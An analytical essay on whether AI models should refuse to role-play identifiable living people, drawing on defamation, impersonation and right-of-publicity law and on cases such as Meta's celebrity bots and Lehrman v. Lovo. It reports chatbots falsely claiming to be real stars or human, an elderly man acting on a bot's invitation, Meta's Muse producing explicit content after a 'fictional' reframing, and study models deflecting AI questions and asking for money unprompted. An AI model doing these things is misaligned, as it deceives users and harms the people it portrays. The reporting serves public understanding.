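# Should AI models refuse to role-play identifiable living people?

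## What a model is asked to do when it role-plays a real person

Generative AI models can imitate a particular person's writing and voice and produce video of their face. Role-play here means that a model produces words, sound or images in the first person as someone else. Often that is an invented character, and few people object. When it is an identifiable living person, the model speaks as someone who usually never agreed to it and who may have to live with the consequences. Developers, courts and legislatures disagree about which role-play of real people a model should refuse. The disagreement is hard to follow in the abstract because "role-playing a real person" covers very different acts.

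Seven sample requests make the differences easier to see. In all seven the person portrayed is alive and has not consented.

1. A user asks for a written spoof of a press conference by a serving head of government.
2. A fan asks for a romance story about the members of a living pop group and plans to post it on a fan archive.
3. Someone wants a public chatbot that bears a singer's name, flirts with whoever writes to it and says it is her.
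4. A company wants a paid adviser bot that speaks as a living psychologist.
5. A user asks for a realistic video, labelled parody, in which a senator confesses to a crime.
6. An employee wants to rehearse a pay talk in private, with the model playing the employee's own boss.
7. A user wants a sexual chat in which the model plays a named actor.

The romance story is a borderline case under the definition, since a narrator can tell it in the third person, but it belongs with the others because its dialogue still gives real people lines they never spoke.

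### The facts that differ

| Request | Medium | Audience | Disclosure | Identity for sale? | Sexual? | Person portrayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Press conference spoof | Text | Whoever the user shows | Evident if the joke is | No | No | Head of government |
| 2. Pop group romance | Text | Archive readers | The archive presents it as fiction | No | Perhaps | Celebrities |
| 3. Singer chatbot | Live chat | The public | None; it claims to be her | Perhaps | Flirtation | Celebrity |
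| 4. Psychologist bot | Live chat | Paying customers | Up to the company | Yes | No | Professional, perhaps little known |
| 5. Senator's confession | Realistic video | Anyone online | Parody label | No | No | Senator |
| 6. Pay talk | Live chat | The user alone | The user set up the fiction | No | No | Private individual |
| 7. Actor sex chat | Live chat | The user alone | The user set up the fiction | Perhaps | Yes | Celebrity |

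The medium affects how much an audience believes. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released an AI video of Senator Chuck Schumer speaking a line he had really said. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, objected that the committee could have laid the quotation over a picture of Schumer instead (WBAA, 2025). The words would have been the same, but the video also gave viewers the impression that they had watched him say them.

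A text persona, meaning role-play in writing only, may still fool people. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) compared answers written by 2024 models with the real answers of the people imitated. Judges rated the imitations as more authentic and more relevant than the originals.

The requests also differ, regardless of realism, in whether anyone can check the output before its audience sees it. The spoof, the romance and the video are finished works that the user can review, edit or decide not to publish. In the four live chats, the model answers one message at a time, and no one checks a reply before the other party reads it. The person who sets up the singer bot therefore cannot know in advance what it will tell strangers.

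The audience for a role-play can range from one person to the general public. The employee rehearsing a pay talk writes the scene and is its only reader. By contrast, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reported in August 2025 that a Meta employee had built a set of bots, including two of Swift. Meta described the bots as product tests. Users had interacted with that employee's bots, including those not based on celebrities, more than 10 million times.

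Disclosure is probably the hardest of the facts to pin down, though it looks the simplest. Many of the celebrity bots on Meta's services were labelled "parody", but during several weeks of testing by Reuters the bots often insisted that they were the real stars. That contradicts the label on the profile, and the user is reading the conversation. Bots on other services make similar claims. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked characters on Character.AI, a site where users talk to personas, whether they were human. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes one reply that begins "Yes, I am", and an Oscar Wilde bot called itself "quite human".

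In video, the more common problem is that viewers miss the label. The NRSC released an 85-second ad in March 2026 in which a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reads out his old social media posts and adds admiring remarks that there is no evidence he made. The words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen for almost the whole ad, but they are small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner. Farid, who examines fakes professionally, told Dale in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that he missed them on first viewing. A bigger label might not fix this. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue researcher who has studied thousands of deepfakes, pointed in Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) to research suggesting that disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading voters. So the parody label on the senator's confession helps, but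 how much depends on where it is placed and whether reposts keep it.

All seven requests involve money, if only because developers charge for their models or profit from the attention they draw. A narrower question is whether someone is selling the identity itself. In August 2025, the writing tool Grammarly began offering "Expert Review", which gave AI-generated editing advice under the names of writers such as Stephen King and Kara Swisher. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* describes it as a feature for paid users. The names were the attraction. The companies of the motivational speaker Tony Robbins made a similar complaint in July 2025 about chatbot replicas of him, alleging "digital, commercialized impersonation", according to Mealey's (2025), in *AI Chatbots Replicate Tony Robbins' Protected Works, Motivational Speaker Says*. Gauci,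 a lawyer who has written on the suit, counts at least eleven bots and notes that the companies say the bots copy his coaching style as well as his persona. The psychologist bot in request 4 is this kind of product, and the most directly relevant law is the right of publicity, a mostly state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity.

Sexual content raises an objection that does not depend on deception. A user who asks for a sexual chat with an actor knows that the actor is not there. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) reports that Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Meta's chatbot Muse by posing as one of her own fans and asking it to play her. Muse at first declined to portray her as agreeing to everything, responding that "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay". But it agreed to play a "fictional" version that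 matched her in every respect, and the role-play became explicit.

Vanniall ran the test because fans had told her that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. Like the employee preparing for the pay talk, they were rehearsing a conversation with a real person. But the fan in Vanniall's test rehearsed ignoring a refusal, and Cole reports that Muse encouraged it.

The last fact is whether the person is a public figure or a private individual. A public figure is someone whose office or fame makes their conduct a subject of public discussion, and anyone else is a private individual. The senator is a public figure and the boss is a private individual, but the psychologist could be either, since they may be famous or may be known only to a few hundred colleagues. The difference also affects how much information the model has about the person. It has usually been trained on thousands of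 pages by and about a head of government, but all it has on the boss is what the employee types in, so it imitates the employee's impression of the boss.

### Who acts

Four parties can be involved in a single role-play. The user requests it. A business may have built a product on the model, with standing instructions about whom to play and how. The developer trained the model and wrote the rules for its use. A platform may host the output.

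The user, the business and the model's developer played separate roles in Grammarly's feature. A user pasted in a draft, and Grammarly, which belongs to a company named Superhuman, chose the experts' names and sold the service. The text came from GPT, OpenAI's family of models, as the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* notes. In March 2026, the journalist Julia Angwin brought a class action against the business that had chosen the names. A platform can also carry content it had no part in making. X, for example, carried a parody video of Kamala Harris that Christopher Kohls made with AI during the 2024 presidential campaign. Elon Musk reposted it there, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* recounts.

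Meta filled several roles at once with the celebrity bots. It supplied the AI and the bot-building tool, ran the social networks where the bots appeared, and employed one of the people who made them. In *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, Villanueva (2026) makes the same observation about X, where a single company runs the network, the Grok model and the interface that displays its answers. According to the ABA Journal, plaintiffs in deepfake cases are shifting towards suing AI companies, including in a January 2026 class action against Grok's developer, xAI, over sexualised images of women.

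The user knows what the role-play is for, the business knows what it is charging for, and the platform sees the finished post but not the prompt. The developer writes its rules before any request arrives, and the model that applies them has only the conversation and any instructions from the business. Unlike the later controls, a refusal by the model can prevent an item from being made, but the model has to apply the rules without information about where the item would end up.

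### Defamation, free speech and Section 230

Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, made to someone else, that damages the person's reputation. FindLaw lists these elements along with fault on the speaker's part. According to the Digital Media Law Project, a private individual who sues generally has to show negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

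Courts are only now working out how this applies to chatbots. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over its chatbot's false accusations against him, including one of sexual assault. Google replied that it had not "published" anything in the legal sense, that no identifiable audience had relied on the output, and that Starbuck, as a public figure, must prove actual malice, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. A Delaware judge let the case go forward in July 2026, calling it "a new frontier for defamation law", as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The ruling did not find Google liable. The case differs from most role-play because Starbuck is complaining about answers the chatbot presented as fact. Someone who orders a spoof knows the quotations are made up, though people who see it later may not.

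The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops government from restricting most speech, including fiction and ridicule of the powerful. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. Courts have not settled whether it covers a chatbot's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI's maker after her son's suicide, which she attributed to his conversations with a bot based on *Game of Thrones*. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech (quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The free-speech group EFF argued in the case that such output can convey the expressive choices of a chatbot's makers and users. The parties settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First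 Amendment*, so no higher court considered the question.

Section 230 is a 1996 federal statute that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. A federal judge relied on this rule when he ruled against a California law that required platforms to take down election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. He reasoned that the platforms had nothing to do with making the videos. The protection has exceptions, including intellectual property law, and a service loses it for content it helped create.

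That last condition is a problem for a company whose model wrote the words. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out two readings. In the first, the model composes new text, so its provider is a creator with no immunity. In the second, the output derives entirely from users' prompts and other people's data, much as search results do. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer take the first view in *Can AI Libel You?*, and it seems the stronger one for role-play, where the user supplies a name and a situation and the model writes the lines. But there was still no binding precedent on the question in August 2026, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

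### Legal duty and developer policy

All of this law sets a minimum. A developer may have to pay for some uses or stop them, but no general rule of US law obliges it to write a spoof or a love story just because doing so would be legal. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a user has no free-speech claim against a private company whose model declines a request. Section 230 also supports the freedom to decline, at least for platforms, because a separate clause protects their good-faith efforts to moderate objectionable material, as Crowell & Moring point out.

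Developers have used this freedom both to restrict depictions of real people and to allow them. In 2024 neither Google nor OpenAI allowed AI-generated images and videos of public figures, many of which would have been lawful. A year later AI companies were "quietly abandoning" such limits, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*. Meta's August 2025 rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but its spokesman said they allowed celebrity characters labeled as parody. The rules also prohibited sexually suggestive images of public figures, but the bots still produced them, which the spokesman attributed to enforcement failures.

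## Impersonation: misleading people about who is speaking

The clearest reason for a model to refuse to play a real person is that the role-play will fool someone. Impersonation means presenting oneself as a real person, or one's content as that person's, in a way that misleads someone about the source. It has four elements: the person is identifiable; someone states or clearly implies that this person is speaking; at least part of the audience is likely to believe this; and harm follows, either to those who believe it or to the person imitated.

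An imitation, however good, is impersonation only when someone falsely presents it as the real person's words. The user who asks for the press conference spoof (request 1) knows that the head of government did not write it, and so does any reader who gets the joke. The employee rehearsing a pay talk (request 6) wants the model to sound as much like the boss as possible, which improves the rehearsal and deceives no one. But even a crude imitation can deceive thousands of people if it carries the right name and photograph.

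A false claim can also do damage when it involves no identifiable person. *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*, a report by 404 Media, describes a June 2025 letter from four US senators about Meta bots that gave users false licence numbers and credentials. The bots did not use any particular therapist's identity. The bot in request 4 does use a particular psychologist's identity, and it becomes impersonation if the company lets customers think that the psychologist wrote or approved the advice.

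A bot's builder can make the false claim by choosing the name and picture, the model can make it by answering "yes" when someone asks whether the singer is really there, and a user can make it by posting the output as a genuine quotation. The model directly controls only its own answers, but it can decline instructions to keep up the pretence.

### The law on false claims of source

The main federal statute is the Lanham Act, the US trademark law. Section 43(a) lets a person sue when someone uses a name or other identifying sign, in connection with goods or services, in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether the plaintiff is connected with the product or approves of it. Lawyers call this false endorsement when the plaintiff is a celebrity. Unlike a right of publicity claim, it requires the plaintiff to show likely confusion. *Is This Real?* (2026), an overview by the law firm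 Wiley Rein, treats existing intellectual property law of this kind as applying to AI imitations alongside the newer state statutes.

The leading example is *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). The singer Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, sued over a radio advertisement for Doritos in which another singer copied his gravelly voice. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that celebrities could sue for false endorsement even if they did not compete with the advertiser. It also found enough evidence for the jury to conclude that listeners would probably think Waits endorsed the product. The court struck out the damages for this claim only because they duplicated his award under state law.

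The Lanham Act is less helpful to people whose voices or faces the public does not recognise. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors sued a company, alleging that it had sold AI copies of their voices. A federal judge in New York dismissed their claims under the Act but let some state-law claims continue. He reasoned that the voices were the product itself and did not indicate to buyers who made or endorsed it.

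A person who has endorsed a brand may still object to what the brand shows her doing. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports a suit by a content creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY. She says the company then used AI to make a version of her and posted a video in which she appeared partially nude. If she is right, viewers who thought she had posed for the video were misled, even though she had endorsed the brand.

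California's online impersonation offence, section 528.5 of the Penal Code, applies to anyone who knowingly and without consent "credibly impersonates another actual person" online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, even if no product is involved. An impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it or would have. The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine and a year in county jail, and a victim who suffers loss can sue for damages and a court order.

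The offence fits scammers well but is a rather poor fit for people who build celebrity chatbots. Someone who builds a singer bot to gain followers may want only attention, and a prosecutor would have to prove a worse purpose. The test is also whether someone would believe that "the defendant" was the person impersonated, so a builder whose software produces the replies might argue that nobody mistook him for the singer.

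The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has a *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* that prohibits posing as a government, a business, or one of their officials or agents. The rule would therefore apply to a fraudster posing as the head of government in request 1, but not to one posing as the victim's cousin. A bot that claimed to represent a singer's touring company might fall under the rule even if a bot that claimed to be the singer did not.

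In early 2024 the FTC proposed adding a ban on impersonating individuals to its Impersonation Rule, citing AI-generated deepfakes as one reason. It also sought comment on extending liability to those who knowingly supply the means of impersonation, which could matter a lot to AI developers. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* records that the consumer group described its experience with celebrity impersonation scams and later spoke at the FTC's informal hearing in January 2025. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 still lists the Impersonation Rule among current rulemakings, but doesn't specify which amendment is under way or its stage. There is no sign that the FTC has adopted the ban on impersonating individuals, though it can still act against companies under its general power over deceptive business practices.

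### Meta's celebrity chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters found dozens of bots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of stars including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. These bots came close to a textbook case of impersonation. Users had made many of them with Meta's bot-building tool, and some portrayed children, such as the 16-year-old actor Walker Scobell. A product leader in Meta's generative AI division made two Swift bots and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton.

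Besides claiming to be the real stars, the bots routinely made sexual advances and often proposed meeting in person. When the test user said he was single, one of the Swift bots asked whether he liked blonde girls and suggested that they "write a love story" together. The employee's Swift bots invited him to the singer's home in Nashville and to her tour bus. These invitations make the false claim more dangerous, because someone who believed it could act on them. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that stars already face stalkers and that such bots could add to the danger.

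The employee's other bots included a dominatrix and a "Roman Empire Simulator", so we don't know how many of the more than 10 million interactions were with the Swift and Hamilton bots. Still, the total weakens Meta's explanation that the bots were product tests, because members of the public were evidently using them.

Meta's main defence was that the bots were labelled as parody, but Reuters also found bots without the label. Meta took down the employee's bots soon after Reuters began testing them, and shortly before publication it deleted about a dozen bots, some of them labelled as parody. Its spokesman declined to comment on the removals, which make the defence harder to accept even for the labelled bots. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the bots would qualify for the legal protection given to some imitations, which is a question of parody and transformative use.

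None of the stars appears to have sued Meta over the bots, although Hathaway's spokesman said at the time that she was considering her response. Official action has mostly concerned children. Before the celebrity story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into Meta's chatbots after reports of "romantic" exchanges with minors (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide (Diallo, 2026). Neither step settled whether a company may let a bot tell adults that it is a living person.

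Request 3, the flirting singer chatbot, is for much the same thing, and a model should refuse it. Some strangers who write to the bot will believe the singer is answering. A fan may spend money or travel to meet her, though she never wrote to him, and he may turn up at her home. The model doesn't have to guess at the purpose, as it does with most requests, because the deception is written into the instructions.

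The refusal does not depend on whether the builder would lose in court, which is uncertain for the reasons above. The model can offer to play an invented singer instead. If the builder dropped the false claim and let the bot admit it was an AI, impersonation would no longer be the main objection, but the flirtation and the use of her name to attract users would still be objectionable.

### How well models imitate particular people

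A fan who has never corresponded with a singer has little basis for judging a bot that imitates the singer. Friends and relatives are harder to fool, and researchers have used them to measure how good such imitations are.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) recruited 114 judges to chat by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The experiment covered 12 people, who provided their message histories. Three commercial models received a sample chat and a searchable store of memories drawn from those messages. The researchers also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, directly on the messages. The pass rate below is the share of chats in which the judge decided they were talking to the real person.

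| Partner in the chat | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with sample chat and memories | 5.4% |
| o1, with sample chat and memories | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with sample chat and memories | 25.0% |
| Llama trained on 500 examples, with memories | 25.4% |
| Llama trained on the fullest message history, with memories | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

The judges knew what the study was about, and they rejected the real person in almost three chats out of ten. Most of them were computer science students with some experience of AI. People who receive an ordinary message are less suspicious, so the 44% pass rate probably understates how often such a model would succeed outside the laboratory. Training the model cost less than $5 in computing.

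Asking "Are you AI?" did not help the judges, because the models stayed in character and deflected the question. Questions about current events or the person's surroundings worked much better, though news questions are presumably a weaker test of a model that can search the web. The researchers also tested a scam in which the model, posing as a real person, invents an emergency and asks for money. Many models refused when directly asked to do this, but when the researchers supplied a payment handle, the models asked for money without being told to.

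*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested the model against people. In its Personal Imitation Game, a questioner chats with the target and an impersonator at the same time and has up to ten minutes to pick the target. All three know one another. When all the players were human, questioners chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, little better than chance.

The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the model and one of his friends both imitated him, and the questioner picked the model as the real author seven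 times. In another twenty rounds, the model faced the author himself, and the questioner picked the author thirteen times.

Neither result differs statistically from chance, so the study cannot establish that the model imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it loses to him. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Those who noticed something wrong often described exaggeration, such as too many emojis or "Yo bruh" repeated three times.

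The two experiments relied on messages that the imitated people handed over, but influencers and celebrities have already published much of what an imitator needs. In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to imitate how six Taiwanese financial influencers reply to followers' comments, with the influencers' consent. Their method records how each influencer tends to react to a type of comment, for example with thanks to praise or with a sharp answer to hostility. Human raters gave the replies an average of 3.68 out of 5 for fidelity, compared with 3.67 for a simpler method that showed the model similar past replies. The raters did not have to tell real replies from generated ones, so the study did not measure how often people can detect the imitation. But the scores suggest that someone's old public replies are enough for a fair imitation of new ones.

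None of this work tested a celebrity bot on fans, the situation in request 3. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Both experiments with friends also used models from 2024, and models have improved a lot since. A developer therefore cannot excuse a deceptive persona by arguing that nobody would fall for it.

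### Whether disclosure is enough

A disclaimer can correct the false claim that impersonation depends on, but courts do not assume that it will. In trademark cases they treat a disclaimer as evidence about how likely confusion is, and in *Home Box Office v. Showtime* (1987) a federal appeals court in New York expected the defendant to prove that its disclaimers would significantly reduce confusion. The NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas, would not accept a disclaimer as a defence. A disclaimer's effect depends largely on who sees it and how they interpret it.

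A user who knows from the start that the model is playing a part is not a victim of impersonation, with or without a label. Robert Mahari of Stanford, in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), thinks that most people who use AI companions probably do not believe the companions are human. A disclosure tells such users nothing new. The employee rehearsing a pay talk, for example, would gain nothing if the pretend boss stopped every few lines to say it was an AI. The person portrayed may have other complaints, such as sexual content, which a disclosure would not address.

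Some users read the AI label and stop believing it, or never take it in. Bue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona derived from one the company had created with Kendall Jenner. The bot invited him to visit it in New York. He fell on the way, and died in March 2025. Newser's *In Facebook's Chats, the 'Darker Side' of AI Emerges* reports that "AI" appeared under the bot's name and that the chat opened with a warning that AI generated the messages, but new messages pushed the warning off the screen. Futurism's *Big Sis Billie* notes that his messages suggest he did not know the bot was fake.

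Meta said that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be" her, RNZ (2025) reported. The company did not answer questions about why it lets chatbots claim to be real people. The case is therefore weak evidence about impersonating Jenner, but it is strong evidence that a user can have a correct label on the screen and still act on what the bot tells him.

A label can even strengthen the false belief. In 2023 a mother asked her nine-year-old daughter why Jenner's AI character was named Billie, and the girl guessed that Jenner "doesn't want people to know it's her" (Fortune, 2023). The different name was a sign that the character was not Jenner, but the girl took it as a disguise. A fan could similarly mistake the word "parody" on the Swift bots for the singer's own joke, since the word does not indicate that they are software.

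Mahari doubts that a one-line disclaimer will be enough, partly because it is hard to ensure that the bot never contradicts it. This seems right, so the replies in a live chat must be consistent with the disclosure on the profile. A model can stay in character while the user is plainly playing along. It should drop the character when the user sincerely asks whether the real person is there, or starts to act as if they were, for example by planning a trip or offering money. When it is unclear whether a question is sincere, the model should tell the truth, because a mistaken "yes, it's really me" could lead to what happened to Bue, which is worse than interrupting the fiction.

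Third parties who see only a screenshot are in a worse position than either kind of user. They have no profile to check and cannot ask the bot anything. The screenshot may show a singer's name, her photograph and one startling message, but not the reply in which the bot said it was an AI. Even if the original user knew it was a bot, that doesn't help the third parties or the singer. Anyone can also copy a line of text without its label. A video maker can at least put the label in the image itself, as the NRSC did, though viewers may overlook it.

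Impersonation is a weaker reason to refuse text role-play than to refuse realistic voice or video, which is much harder to make by hand. A hoaxer can type a false quotation under a singer's name, or fake a screenshot of one, without any model, so refusing every text persona would prevent few such hoaxes. When someone crops the label out of an honest role-play and posts the rest as real, that person makes the false claim. Companies can reduce the risk by putting a short notice beside every reply, so that most screenshots include it. A model can help by declining to format a spoof as a genuine document, such as a press release on a real office's letterhead with no sign that it is a spoof.

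## The right of publicity: using someone's identity for gain

A company can profit from a person's name without misleading anyone. Even if a disclaimer beside every reply from the adviser bot in request 4 said that the psychologist had no part in it, she might still object that the company is making money from her name. The right of publicity addresses that objection because a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was confused.

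### From baseball cards to a human cannonball

The right of publicity grew out of privacy law. Early in the twentieth century, New York made it an offence to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue. This suited people who wanted to be left alone but was less useful to celebrities, who were willing to appear in advertisements if they were paid.

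In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), Haelan had bought the exclusive right to use certain baseball players' photographs to sell its gum. Topps, a rival, then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy, so Haelan had nothing to enforce against anyone else. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed and held that a player also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, which he can license exclusively. The court called this a "right of publicity".

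The US Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed a 15-second human cannonball act, approximately, at an Ohio fair. A television reporter filmed all of it after Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the evening news. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the station from Zacchini's claim. The majority reasoned that people who could watch the whole act on television would have less reason to pay to see it. Few uses of a person's identity take so much of what the person sells, so the decision is weak support for broader claims.

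Lee (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right of Publicity*, counted about 38 states that recognise the right for living people. The rules vary a lot. For example, Michigan does not recognise a right in one's voice, and Nevada expressly permits celebrity impersonators.

### What a claimant has to prove

California and New York laws matter most because much of the technology and entertainment industry is in those states. California has two versions of the claim, one that judges developed and one in section 3344 of its Civil Code.

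| | California common law | California Civil Code 3344 | New York Civil Rights Law 50 and 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant used | The person's identity | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice |
| Purpose of the use | The defendant's advantage, commercial or otherwise | On or in products, or to advertise or sell them | Advertising or trade, within New York |
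| Consent | Absent | Absent beforehand | Absent in writing |
| Knowledge | Not required | Required | Required only for punitive damages |
| Harm and remedy | The claimant must show injury | The greater of $750 or actual losses, plus profits | Damages and a court order; the use is also a misdemeanour |

Judge Oetken sets out the New York elements in his *Opinion and Order* (2025) in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice actors' case. He explains that a use is for "trade" if it would draw business to the firm, and that the statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. Section 3344 has similar exemptions for news, public affairs and political campaigns. The First Amendment limits these claims further, especially for parody and fiction.

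None of these laws requires the claimant to be famous. Spokeo, a people-search site, used people's "teaser" profiles to sell subscriptions. It has reached a $10 million preliminary settlement with plaintiffs from nine states, according to Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row*. A psychologist known only to a few hundred colleagues could therefore sue over request 4, though she might not recover much.

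### Reasons for the right, and objections to them

Schwartz (2025) points out in *AI Influencers and a Right of Publicity* that courts and scholars have not settled on a single justification for the right. This matters for AI because a model would refuse different requests depending on the justification.

One justification for the right is that it rewards labour. A singer spends years making her name valuable, so she should receive the income from it. *Zacchini* fits this argument well. But fame also depends on audiences, journalists and luck, and the singer has usually been paid already for the songs that made her famous. The argument also gives little reason to protect private individuals, who have done nothing to make their names valuable.

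Another justification for the right is that it prevents free riding. A company that puts the psychologist's name on its bot benefits from trust that she earned and pays nothing for it. But people often benefit from each other's work without owing anything, as a café does when the theatre next door draws a crowd. To show that the company's gain is unjust, one must first show that the value of the name belongs to the psychologist, which is the point in dispute.

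The third justification is autonomy, the idea that people should decide for themselves what they lend their names to. This explains why money cannot fully compensate someone like Tom Waits, who would not do commercials at any price. The main objection is that such control could easily become a veto over biographies, news reports and jokes. Autonomy is also an awkward basis for a right that people can sell. Oetken describes a trademark case in which the Cousteau Society, to which Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights, successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her own business. In another, a court ordered an influencer to hand over her social media accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, though an appeals court later set aside part of that ruling.

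Autonomy seems the best of the three for AI personas, because a persona attributes new opinions and advice to the person. It needs a limit, though, and the commercial-use requirement provides one. A student who privately asks a model to argue like a famous economist also attributes new opinions to a real person, but makes no commercial use of that person's identity.

### How far identity reaches

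*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) concerned a car commercial that imitated Bette Midler's voice but did not use her name or photograph. Ford's advertising agency had wanted Midler to sing one of her hits. When her agent declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. The agency had permission to use the song.

The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that section 3344 did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was the other singer's, but it allowed her claim under common law. The ruling covered only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court relied on it four years later in Waits's case.

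*White v. Samsung* (1992) went much further. Samsung ran a humorous advertisement set in the future, in which a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery stood beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, had not agreed to it. The court found that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but it let her common-law claim proceed because viewers would know whom Samsung meant. It reasoned that an advertiser should not escape liability by finding a new way to evoke a celebrity.

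Judge Alex Kozinski dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case. He argued that the decision gave celebrities a right over anything that reminds the public of them. He pointed out that nobody would have recognised White in a robot with a wig without the game board, so the decision let her control a reference to her role on a show she did not own. He also wrote that "overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it," and thought the decision left too little room for parody and for the borrowing that all creative work depends on.

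Kozinski's argument is stronger for language models than it was for Samsung. Almost any fluent imitation of a type, such as a blunt celebrity chef, will remind some readers of a particular person. If evoking someone were enough to make developers liable, they would have reason to block stock characters as well as real people.

### *Lehrman v. Lovo*, claim by claim

Oetken's ruling shows how the older law applies to an AI product. He was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he assumed the actors' factual allegations were true.

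Lovo sells text-to-speech software. In 2019 and 2020, people working for the company hired Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, without identifying themselves. Sage received $400 to record what they told her were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lehrman received $1,200 after a Lovo employee promised him that the recordings were for academic research. In 2023 the two heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice on a podcast. They found that Lovo was selling a copy of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and a copy of Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

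| Claim | Result, July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Messages on Fiverr limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| False association (Lanham Act) | Failed | The voices were the product and did not identify its source |
| False advertising (Lanham Act) | Failed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones; a false claim to own the rights falls outside the Act |
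| Copyright: Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used part of it in promotional presentations |
| Copyright: AI training | Failed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned voices' output | Failed | Copyright law permits new recordings that imitate the sound of old ones |
| Contributory copyright infringement | Failed | The actors identified no customer who had copied the originals |
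| New York Civil Rights Law 50 and 51 | Survived | "Voice" includes a digital clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it allegedly lacked |
| Fraud | Failed | It repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Failed | The Civil Rights Law displaces such claims |

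On the Civil Rights Law claims, Lovo mainly argued that the original statute must not cover digital replicas of living people, because the legislature had to amend the law later to protect dead performers from them. Oetken replied that New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a person's "portrait", so the legislature had no need to mention living people. He also rejected the idea that Lovo could avoid liability by giving the voices made-up names, which would have opened a huge loophole.

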